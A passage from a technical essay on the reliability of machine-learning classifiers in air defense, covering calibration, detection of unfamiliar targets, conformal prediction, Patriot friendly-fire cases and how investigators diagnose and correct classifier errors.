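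The 90 percent figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, so accuracy did not necessarily fall from 90 to 25 percent. Simpson said the program had performed well under the original conditions but gave no accuracy figure for them, and didn't disclose the type of sensor, the number of test cases or the kind of algorithm. Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders can't tell which change caused the poor performance. The result is plausible given the losses on radar images at new angles, but the only evidence is one round number about an experimental program from five years ago.

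A much better-documented test of moving a drone detector to new places comes from Ukraine, although that detector uses microphones. Comparable public tests of one radar classifier at several sites, or on several radars, seem to be very rare. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026) uses recordings from Zvook, a Ukrainian company that makes acoustic sensors for air defense. The training recordings came from field tests away from the fighting. One evaluation set was recorded in winter, partly in combat zones. Another was recorded in spring, entirely in combat zones and at locations that were new to the networks.

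Zvook's own model detected 93.7 percent of the small-drone recordings in the winter set and 59.9 percent in the spring set. The published counts imply that it also mistook more of the other recordings for small drones, about 1 in 150 in spring compared with about 1 in 3,000 in winter. Some of these may have been recordings of larger drones, which were far more common in the spring set and counted as wrong answers in the test. The best combination of new models detected 73.9 percent of the small drones in the spring set.

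The team mixed background noise from both kinds of microphone, including those at the front, into the training recordings. This lowered a model's F1 score, which combines the share of drones detected with the share of alarms that are correct, from 96.2 to 83.2 percent on the winter set, but raised it from 59.7 to 75.6 percent on the spring set. Developers who tested only on the familiar winter set might well have discarded their most valuable improvement.

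Some of these recordings came from working anti-aircraft sensors, so the study is about the closest public evidence on learned classifiers in a fielded air-defense system. It is unclear whether Zvook's crews use the version the team tested. For fielded air-defense radars, no official test report with a learned classifier's error rates in changed conditions appears to be public. The error rates of Patriot's written rules aren't public either, so they can't be used for comparison.

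## Whether a learned classifier can tell when it is likely to be wrong

The experimental Air Force program that was right about 25 percent of the time reported about 90 percent confidence in its answers. If its confidence had fallen along with its accuracy, analysts would have known to ignore it. ARI doubts that either software or operators can reliably catch such errors in time. The two main remedies are to adjust a classifier's confidence until it matches its accuracy and to add a check that flags inputs unlike the training data.

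### Measuring misplaced confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 labels given with 80 percent confidence, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

P(label is correct | stated confidence is p) = p, for every p.

To measure how far a classifier falls short, engineers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 tracks:

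| Average confidence | Tracks | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 5 points |
| 98% | 700 | 630 | 90% | 8 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of tracks in each bin. Here it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.1 points. The bottom row matters most to an air-defense crew because it contains the labels the crew is least likely to question, and 70 of them are wrong.

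A low expected calibration error (ECE) is not enough to make a classifier useful. Over Iraq in 2003, a program that labelled everything "friendly, 99.98 percent" would have been almost perfectly calibrated and would have missed every missile. Rare classes also barely affect ECE. Even if a classifier were fully confident and wrong about all nine missiles, those errors would add at most 9/41,009, or about 0.02 percentage points.

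### Temperature scaling and ensembles

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were usually overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4 to 10 percentage points in most of their tests. This may be because, even after a network labels almost every training example correctly, the training algorithm can still reduce its measure of error by raising the network's confidence.

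The remedy they recommend, temperature scaling, uses a single number. A network produces a raw score for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. With two classes, only the gap g between the raw scores matters, and the confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

The temperature T is normally 1, which gives a confidence of 95 percent when g is 3. Raising T to 2 lowers the confidence to 82 percent without changing the label. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples held back from training. On one set of photographs with 100 classes, choosing T this way reduced a large network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

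Guo and colleagues assume that the held-back examples and the later test cases come from the same distribution. Suppose that the classifier correctly identified 82 percent of tracks with a gap of 3 in peacetime, so that T = 2 was right. If jamming reduces its accuracy on such tracks to 60 percent but leaves the gap at 3, the classifier will still report 82 percent. The right temperature would now be 7.4, and engineers could find it only from labelled tracks recorded under jamming.

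Engineers can build an ensemble by training several networks on the same data from different random starting points, then averaging their probabilities. Where the training data don't determine the answer, the networks may disagree, which lowers the average. If five networks put the chance of a missile at 99, 95, 90, 40 and 30 percent, the ensemble reports 71 percent. The method fails when all the networks learn the same misleading pattern, such as identifying tanks by the ground around them.

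Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these methods after a shift. They distorted two collections of photographs in 80 ways, with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and also corrupted data on online advertising. The resulting ECE, in percentage points, was:

| Test data | One network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
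| Photographs, 10 classes: median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Photographs, 10 classes: upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes: median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes: upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Advertising data: median | 9.7 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

Ensembles held up best on the photographs, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. On the advertising data, neither method beat a single uncorrected network.

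These distorted inputs all belonged to classes that the networks knew, but new classes were harder. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 percent of the labels given with at least 90 percent confidence were correct.

### Ways to flag an unfamiliar target

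The simplest check for an unfamiliar input is to flag any track on which the classifier's highest probability is low. Engineers often call this probability softmax confidence, after the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities. The check can miss unfamiliar inputs because the probabilities must add up to 1 even when no available label fits.

The invented four-weight score for anti-radiation missiles can give a nearly certain wrong answer for an object far outside the training data. Suppose a piece of debris falls toward the radar at 2,000 meters per second and 60° below the horizontal. The weighted sum is −6 + 20 + 12 = 26, which gives a missile score within a few trillionths of 1. Faster or steeper debris would be even further from the training data, yet its score would be even closer to 1.

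Energy scores use the size of the raw scores as well as the gap between them. For two classes with raw scores a and b, the energy is

E = −log(e^a + e^b).

Raw scores of 10 and 5 give the same softmax confidence as 2 and −3, about 99.3 percent, but their energies are about −10 and −2, respectively. Familiar inputs tend to produce larger raw scores and therefore lower energies, so the second input is more likely to be unfamiliar. The falling debris would still pass an energy check because its raw score is very large.

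A distance check would catch the debris. Before a network assigns a label, its last hidden layer turns the input into a list of numbers, which engineers treat as a point in "feature space". They can flag a new input whose point is too far from those of the training examples, or from every known class's average point.

Extreme-value models help decide how far a point can be from a known class before it is treated as unknown. Engineers fit a curve to only the largest distances in the training data, since typical distances give little information about the edge of a class. For example, with the invented curve F(d) = 1 − e^(−(d/10)^8), a point at distance 9 gets an "unknown" weight of 35 percent, and one at distance 11 gets 88 percent. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Known Meets Unknown* that such models often perform poorly when the feature space has many dimensions.

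Researchers mostly compare these checks by two measures, both of which appear in the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 50 percent, and a perfect check scores 100. The false-positive rate at 95 percent detection is the share of familiar inputs that the check flags when engineers set it to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones. (Some papers swap the two groups.)

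A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a high false-positive rate. If the suspicion scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 88 percent must flag about half of the familiar inputs to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

### Ships the classifier never saw

In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026), Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues in Pisa tested such checks on radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They used six foundation models, leaving each model's weights unchanged and training a small classifier on its output. The images came from the FUSARShip collection, which has a resolution of about 1.5 meters, and the OpenSARShip collection, which has a resolution of about 20 meters.

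The classifiers' accuracy fell sharply when they were trained on one collection and tested on the other. After training on OpenSARShip, a model called Prithvi labelled 64.5 percent of FUSARShip's images correctly, which is about the share of those images that show cargo ships. It recognized 99.8 percent of the cargo ships, none of the tankers and 0.3 percent of the fishing vessels. Its balanced accuracy, the average over the three classes, was 33.3 percent, the same as guessing. When classifiers were trained on FUSARShip and tested on OpenSARShip, the best balanced accuracy was 45.6 percent.

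The team then removed one ship type at a time from training and measured whether four signals could pick it out as unknown. Besides softmax confidence, they used the distance to the nearest class average, the distance to the average of all training images, and "dropout variance". For that last signal, the program runs the classifier ten times with some of its units randomly switched off and measures how much the answers vary. This table gives the AUROC of the best of the six models in each case:

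| Collection and missing type | Softmax confidence | Dropout variance | Distance to nearest class | Distance to overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip, cargo | 62.9 | 51.7 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| FUSARShip, fishing | 42.1 | 49.0 | 66.3 | 58.1 |
| FUSARShip, tanker | 42.5 | 50.2 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| OpenSARShip, cargo | 45.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 55.6 |
| OpenSARShip, fishing | 75.0 | 52.0 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
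| OpenSARShip, tanker | 58.4 | 51.5 | 48.0 | 48.7 |

Several softmax figures are below 50. With FUSARShip's tankers, for example, all six models tended to assign higher confidence to unknown ships than to known ones. A crew that trusted high confidence would have done worse than one that ignored it. Dropout variance was close to useless, which Awais and colleagues expected because they applied dropout only to the small classifier on top.

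Distance was the best signal overall, but these figures overstate how well it would work in practice. The best model varied with which ships were missing, and engineers who don't know what the next unknown target will be can't pick the best model in advance. Prithvi was the best of the six models at spotting unknown tankers in FUSARShip but the worst at classifying that collection's known ships.

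Distance also gave no warning of Prithvi's collapse on FUSARShip. The two distances identified Prithvi's wrong labels no better than chance, with AUROCs of 45 and 50 percent. In the opposite direction, they reached about 75 percent for the same model. Distance can therefore work after a shift, but engineers couldn't have known beforehand whether it would.

### Unfamiliar images that a network classifies correctly

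Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, examined whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones a network gets wrong. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* ("latent space" is another name for feature space), they trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten MSTAR vehicles, with heavy random noise added, and studied four of the networks in detail.

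Their check measured how far each new image was from its nearest neighbor in the training data. They set the limit so that it would flag about 1 percent of familiar images. It flagged every one of 7,200 photographs of household-sized objects and every one of 7,200 images of pure noise. The results were much less tidy for images of the vehicles themselves:

| Test images | Share flagged | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on flagged images |
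|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% | 92–98% |
| Real, at similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% | 52–78% |
| Real, at an elevation of 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% | 25–80% |

The ranges cover the four networks. The networks had been trained on noisy images, so the noise-free simulated images were unfamiliar, but the networks still classified them well. Rejecting the flagged images would have discarded hundreds of correct labels and prevented few mistakes.

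On the real images, the flag gave some indication of which labels were wrong. The most accurate of the four networks mislabelled 172 of 1,345 images. The check flagged 432 images, of which 96 were mislabelled and 336 were correctly labelled, and it missed the other 76 mistakes. An analyst with plenty of time might accept this performance. At 30°, the same network had the most images flagged and the highest accuracy of the four.

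Rainey and colleagues conclude that a check for unfamiliar data can't replace a measurement of accuracy. They tested one kind of network, mainly with one kind of check, and only 114 of the images were at 30°. But the conclusion follows from the purpose of training, which is to produce a classifier that can handle some inputs that differ from its training examples.

### New targets that resemble known ones

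Noise and photographs of household objects are easy to flag because they look nothing like a tank. *Towards Open World Detection* calls such inputs "far" and new classes that resemble the known ones "near". Near inputs are harder to flag, and choosing a better limit may not solve the problem. A network learns features that separate the classes in its training set, and it may discard whatever would have distinguished a new class from an old one. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that is shown a fox. It may not have learned the features that distinguish a fox from a dog, because it only needed to tell dogs from cats.

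The eight-rotor drone that AirGuard's network mistook for a bird was a case of this kind. A new cruise missile that flies like a small jet might be another, and an enemy can choose to build one. A flagging system that caught every far example in a demonstration may still be of little help against such a missile.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues tried to solve this problem for traffic on industrial control networks, where an unknown class might be a new kind of attack. Their method adds random noise to the classifier's weights several times and compares the average answer with the original one. In their data, answers changed more for known classes than for unknown ones. The method then uses the clearest unknowns to train two more classifiers, which sort the doubtful cases.

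On the data set where the full method did worst, its overall accuracy was 95 percent, compared with 73 percent for the noise test alone. It detected 89 percent of unknown samples there and all of them on the other two data sets. The rival methods were less consistent. One detected 99.9 percent of unknown samples on one data set and 16 percent on another. OpenMax, which uses an extreme-value model, detected between 49 and 80 percent.

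Zhao and colleagues tuned the method separately for each data set, using a fifth of the samples from the unknown classes. An air-defense force would lack such samples in the first days of a war. It could tune the method similarly after recording a few raids by a new drone, but by then the drone would no longer be entirely unknown.

Such methods also have a mathematical limit. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 paper on whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data from familiar examples alone. In general an algorithm can't, because none gets close to the best possible detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data, however many familiar examples it receives.

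The result is easiest to see when the two kinds of data overlap, as when a friendly jet and a new missile can produce identical measurements. The right decision then depends on how common the missile is, which a classifier can't learn from training data that contain no missiles. Ruling out overlap doesn't fully solve the problem, because a gap between the recorded friendly tracks could contain either unrecorded friendly flights or the new missile.

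Fang and colleagues show that, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital radar images technically meet that condition, but even a small one has 256^10,000 possible values, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) identifies cases in which a classifier can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. If engineers know that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, they can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that without such a gap or some other restriction, detection can be unlearnable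 even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

These theorems show that successful detection depends on an assumption about the unknown target, and the training data can't confirm that assumption. They don't show that detection usually fails, but an enemy has a strong incentive to make the assumption false.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids asking for a single label. It returns a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, describes a procedure that works with any trained classifier:

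1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each one, calculate a "nonconformity" score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than q.

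Suppose n is 999 and α is 1 percent, so k is 990. If the 990th score is 0.93, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 7 percent. A track with probabilities of 97 percent for a missile, 2 percent for an aircraft and 1 percent for a drone gets the set {missile}. A track with 90, 8 and 2 percent gets {missile, aircraft}, which means the evidence isn't enough to choose between the two.

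The guarantee needs no assumption that the classifier is any good. It needs the new example to be exchangeable with the held-back ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of landing at any of the n + 1 positions, so

P(new score ≤ q) ≥ k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

If the classifier is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the prediction sets are large. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same formula to decide when to issue a safety alert at a chosen miss rate.

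Even if conditions never change, the guarantee has a serious gap for air defense because it covers only the average over all tracks. A miss rate of 1 percent allows about 410 errors among 41,009 objects, and all nine missiles could be among them. Engineers can fix this by calibrating on missiles separately, but with nine examples, the highest guarantee the formula can give is 90 percent. A 99 percent guarantee requires at least 99 examples.

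A shift in conditions breaks exchangeability, so conformal prediction's coverage guarantee no longer holds. The prediction sets may not grow when this happens, because a classifier that becomes confidently wrong will return small sets that omit the true class. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes that researchers have developed versions meant to stay valid under distribution shift or deliberate tampering. The three main approaches each replace exchangeability with a different requirement.

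One approach gives more weight to held-back examples that resemble the new conditions. The weight for an input x is p_use(x) / p_train(x), which engineers can estimate from unlabelled tracks. This works only if the probability of each label given a measurement hasn't changed, and the weight is undefined for inputs that never occurred before. Another approach adjusts the threshold after every mistake, but this requires learning the true label soon afterwards, which a battery rarely does. The last approach prepares for the worst shift up to a size chosen in advance. A cautious choice makes the sets of predicted labels so large that they may contain every label.

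A network can also learn to predict sets of classes directly. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trains a network to assign belief to groups of classes, such as "missile or aircraft", without having to divide that belief among the individual classes. Manchingal reports that this detects unfamiliar data better than traditional approaches, but the result does not guarantee how a network will perform on a new target.

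### What it costs to ask a crew

Someone has to review the tracks that a classifier flags as doubtful. If it flagged 5 percent of the 41,000 friendly sorties flown over 30 days in 2003, that would be 2,050 flights, or about 68 a day. A battery that saw all of them would have to review one every 21 minutes on average.

The flags would be harder to manage at busy times, because flights bunch together. If a fifth of a day's sorties came back within the same hour, the crew would have about 14 flagged tracks in that hour. Very few of the flagged tracks would be threats. If nine missiles of a new type appeared and the check caught 95 percent of them, only about one flag in 240 would be for a missile.

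The 5 percent figure is also unreliable. Rainey and colleagues set their limit to flag about 1 percent of familiar images, but it flagged 16 to 32 percent of real ones. At a rate of 30 percent, the crew would get a flag every three and a half minutes. An AUROC of 88 percent with 95 percent detection implies a rate of about one half, or a flag every two minutes. The flag rate rises most when conditions have changed most, which is probably also when the crew is busiest.

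Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what it costs in time and danger. Let p be the probability of a threat and r the cost of a check, and assume that the check always finds the right answer. Passing the track to a person is then worthwhile if

r < min(p·C_FN, (1 − p)·C_FP).

In the earlier invented self-defense example, shooting down a friend loses 2 lives and missing a missile loses 10. If waiting for a check does as much harm as losing 0.1 lives, the check is worthwhile for any p between 1 and 95 percent. If the harm equals one life, the range shrinks to between 10 and 50 percent. Above about 1.7 lives, the crew should never wait, and a missile a minute away may put them in that position. These figures assume that the check always finds the right answer, but a real check sometimes won't.

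The formula also relies on p, which has to be calibrated and corrected for the base rate. After a shift it may be neither.

### "Unknown" as a rule's answer

A written rule assigns a label without a confidence estimate. A track descending at 5.1° gets the same label as one descending at 30°. But engineers can include "unknown" among the labels, as they have in Patriot, and decide exactly which tracks receive it.

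Engineers could change the invented rule for anti-radiation missiles so that, among tracks that meet its existing conditions, it labels only those faster than 400 meters per second and descending at more than 15° "missile" and the rest "unknown". With the invented return procedure used earlier, the original rule would have labeled about 92 of 41,000 friendly flights "missile", and the new rule would label all 92 "unknown". That is far fewer than 2,050, and an engineer can list in advance which flights will be affected. However, the new rule would also label a real missile "unknown" if it flew slowly or at a shallow angle.

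Engineers can extend the label to any measurement outside the range they considered, such as the speed of falling debris. A person can read this distance check, and retraining the software will not change it.

A written rule can miss its own errors in the same way as the learned checks, because it returns "unknown" only where the people who wrote it saw room for doubt. The Tornado met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so Patriot's rules gave no grounds for labeling it unknown. The eight-rotor drone posed the same problem for a network because it, too, closely resembled a known class.

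To be useful, an "unknown" label also has to change what people do, and whether it does depends on how the rules of engagement treat unknown tracks. The combat system on the USS Gettysburg labeled both F/A-18s "unknown", and the crew fired at them anyway.

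## Finding and correcting the cause after a failure

Suppose a battery has shot down a friendly aircraft because its classifier labelled the aircraft a missile. Investigators want to know what caused the wrong label, and engineers want to correct the fault without creating new ones. If the battery saved its sensor data and the exact software version, investigators can replay the engagement and should get the same label again, whether the classifier is rule-based or learned. The steps they can take after that depend on the type of classifier.

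### Editing a rule

The invented rule for anti-radiation missiles mislabelled a friendly jet with a failed transponder. A replay shows that the jet met all four conditions but barely exceeded the thresholds for speed (260 meters per second against 250) and descent angle (6° against 5°).

Now suppose intelligence officers believe that the enemy has only one type of anti-radiation missile, which never attacks at less than 450 meters per second. Engineers can then raise the speed threshold from 250 to 400. In this table, every track is heading for the radar and has given no IFF reply:

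| Track | Speed | Descent | Original rule | Narrowed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly jet, failed transponder | 260 m/s | 6° | missile | not a missile |
| Known enemy missile | 700 m/s | 30° | missile | missile |
| Enemy missile that intelligence missed | 320 m/s | 12° | missile | not a missile |

The edit removes the false positive, but the battery will miss a real missile if the intelligence is wrong. The RAF board's proposal to base Patriot's criteria on the known Iraqi threat carried the same risk.

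The rule can only remove the label "missile", and only from tracks moving at between 250 and 400 meters per second, so by itself it can't produce a new false positive.

Investigators can also find unintended errors in written software. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track and intercept a Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a tracking calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. This error had nothing to do with classification, but it shows how specific a diagnosis can be when people can read the code. Reading the code helps much less when the radar measurements are in doubt, as in the F/A-18 case.

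### What changed in Patriot after 2003

The first correction, keeping launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, contributed to the second accident.

The Army then wrote a new version of the software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to address many of the problems of 2003. It also gave the battalion command post a Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the combat information center on a Navy cruiser. If the center worked well, the people in it would take over firing decisions. Hawley saw this as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement.

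In the operational test of PDB-6, Hawley still saw too many shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections were also far too common. Before the test, Hawley's team had warned that soldiers were completing their training events without reaching the required performance. It is therefore hard to say how much of the trouble came from the software and how much from unprepared crews.

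The test also had only one simulator of the necessary kind, which DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, said was not enough for a robust evaluation of a whole battalion. The Army planned to use two in a 2008 test to load Patriot with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. The simulators would also help engineers verify software corrections.

The Army taught crews to question the system's labels and, by 2017, had added oversight of firing decisions. Similar incidents still occurred in later tests, but Hawley gives no counts, so they may have become rarer.

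Some of the British corrections would help with any classifier. According to the Ministry of Defence, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a control authority after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for its return, and that it might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

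Patriot's criteria are still not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the Army narrowed them as the board wanted. If the Army did, it also needed to check that Patriot could still recognize a real anti-radiation missile. DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2016 that the Army had postponed a flight test against such a missile until 2021 because it had no suitable target.

### What a saliency map shows

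An investigator can replay a radar image through a neural network and record every calculation, but the result is millions of numbers. A saliency map tries to summarize them by marking the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind uses the gradient

∂S/∂xᵢ,

which is how fast the score S for a class changes as pixel xᵢ changes. For the invented four-weight score, the gradient of the weighted sum is just the four weights. Grad-CAM, another common method, uses gradients to find the larger regions that support a chosen class. Shaya cites a 2018 study in which Heiligers and Huizing applied it to a network that was 97.6 percent accurate on MSTAR. The maps indicated that the network relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicle types.

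A saliency map can look convincing and still reveal little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of the network the team randomized.

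In another test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize the training examples. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network. An investigator who saw the outline of a jet in such a map might wrongly conclude that the network had based its label on the jet.

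Later papers partly defend the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that Guided Backpropagation passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the network's weights, for instance because the original tests discarded the signs of the pixels' contributions. Both papers accept that a useful map has to depend on the model, so passing such a test is a minimum requirement.

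A stricter test deletes the supposedly important parts of an image first and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did this for seven methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. A lower figure here means that confidence fell faster:

| Order of deletion | Deleted patches turned black | Deleted patches hidden from the network |
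|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When the team blacked out the deleted patches, all the methods did about as well as random deletion, probably because the network was reacting to the unfamiliar black areas. When the team made the network skip the deleted patches instead, the methods' results differed clearly. These differences were not obvious from the maps, because in a scan with a malignant lesion, every method designed to explain a particular class had highlighted the lesion.

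Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether an explanation is faithful, and the existing measures conflict (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). Grad-CAM-family methods designed for ordinary photographs also often explain radar images poorly, according to *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025).

Recent work also attributes decisions to features inside a network rather than to pixels. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a widely used attribution method, on 116 such features by changing each one and observing the output. The importance SHAP gave a feature had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the change's effect. SHAP also didn't reliably predict whether the change would raise or lower the output, which is what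 an engineer planning a correction most needs to know.

### Removing and replacing parts of an image

Investigators can avoid some of these problems by changing the image and running the network again. In a study by Belloni and colleagues that Shaya cites, a trained network's accuracy on MSTAR fell from 98 percent to 33 percent when the ground was hidden and to 27 percent when the vehicle was hidden. Geng and colleagues replaced the ground with different ground instead of hiding it, and accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent.

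For the removal tests, Shaya trained a new network on each set of masked images, so the results show how much information the background contains. Belloni's test measures how much a single trained network depends on the background, which is what investigators would need to know after a shootdown. Some of the lost accuracy in such a test may come from the blank area itself, so replacing the background is probably fairer than erasing it.

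Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a score among the parts of an image. Each part gets its average contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a network's score for the correct vehicle is 0 with nothing visible, 4 with only the vehicle, 3 with only the ground and 10 with both. The ground adds 3 if it comes first and 10 − 4 = 6 if it comes second, so its value is 4.5. By the same calculation, the vehicle's value is 5.5, so the ground accounts for 45 percent of the total.

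Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated such shares for eight networks on MSTAR, with the radar shadow as a third part. The ground's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. It was highest for a network that was 98.2 percent accurate on the test images, so accuracy gave no hint of the problem. (The shares also depend on what fills a removed region.)

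The team then tested a possible cause. In MSTAR, the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground varies by vehicle type, and the pattern is much the same in the training and test images. When the team randomized this contrast, the networks relied less on the ground, although the larger ones still used its texture considerably. This is better evidence than a map alone, because changing the suspected cause also changed the networks' behavior. *IRASNet* (2024) uses a similar measure to check a correction, and reports that its redesigned network relied very little on the ground.

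Engineers can also build a network whose decisions are easier to inspect. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to break a network's features into components that correspond to reflecting shapes, such as corners, edges and cylinders. The final score is a weighted sum of these components, so an investigator could see that, say, corner reflections had produced a wrong label. But the components only approximate the network's original features.

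### Tracing a label to its training examples

A classifier may mislabel a target because of bad training data. The most direct check is to remove an example, retrain the classifier and see whether the label changes, but doing this for every example would take far too long. Engineers can instead estimate how much each example contributed to the error.

The diving jet that the four-weight score mislabelled at 0.55 was flying at 450 meters per second, 2° off the radar line, and descending at 30° with a valid IFF reply. Suppose that during training the classifier gave 0.6 to a real missile at 650 meters per second, with the same angles and no reply. The correct score was 1, so the error was 0.4. If the constant −6 is treated as a weight on an input that is always 1, and the step size is 0.01, correcting that error raised the jet's weighted sum by

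0.01 × 0.4 × (6.5·4.5 + 0.2·0.2 + 3·3 + 0·1 + 1·1) ≈ 0.16.

Adding up such effects over all of training gives an estimate of each example's influence. This can lead investigators to a mislabelled track or a batch of faulty recordings. But the missile in this example was genuine and correctly labelled, and deleting it would make the classifier worse. In a large network, thousands of examples may each have had a small influence, and the estimates are rougher.

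Tracing also can't identify an example that was never collected. If the failure happened because nobody recorded friendly jets in steep dives, investigators have to infer the gap from the examples they have.

### Why correcting one case can break another

Suppose engineers correct the diving jet with one training step of size 0.1. The error is 0.55, so the weight on speed falls by 0.1 × 0.55 × 4.5, or about 0.25, and the other weights and the constant change too. The last column of this table shows what happens if the engineers instead change only the weight on the IFF reply, from −4 to −6:

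| Track | Original score | After the training step | After editing the IFF weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly jet, steep dive, valid reply | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Missile at 700 m/s, descending at 30° | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Missile at 500 m/s, descending at 10° | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Both missiles are 2° off the radar line and silent. The training step corrects the jet's classification but makes the classifier miss the slower missile, because it gives speed and descent less weight for every track. Editing the IFF weight affects only tracks with a valid reply. A small learned classifier can therefore be as easy to correct as a rule, but a large network usually has no single weight an engineer could edit in this way. Retraining on all the examples would recover the slower missile only if the training set contained enough similar ones.

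Engineers measure this side effect by running the old and new classifiers on the same labelled tracks and counting those that only the old one got right. The change in accuracy hides this number, because

change in accuracy = share corrected − share newly broken.

If a new classifier raises accuracy on 10,000 tracks from 97 to 98 percent, it may have corrected 100 labels and introduced no new errors, or corrected 300 and introduced 200.

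In Shaya's experiment with partial libraries, accuracy on the ten neglected vehicle types fell by more than half at the 45° gap. Overall accuracy at the new angle, with every type counted equally, still rose from 22.4 to about 54 percent.

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases after each change to the software. Engineers can reject any version that mislabels an aircraft from a past accident, and limit how many other cases it may mislabel that the previous version got right. Even if a new version introduced no errors in 3,000 independent friendly flights, it could still produce 41 new false positives in 41,000 sorties, by the 3/n calculation used earlier.

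Such a test catches only errors that resemble its cases. In Shaya's experiment, the test would have needed images of the ten neglected types at the new angle, and engineers who had those images would probably have used them for training. Using the same recordings for training and testing doesn't work, because a network may memorize them. After a shootdown, engineers may have only one recording of the failure, so they would need simulated variations of it to check that the correction also works for similar flights.

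### Side effects in large rule sets

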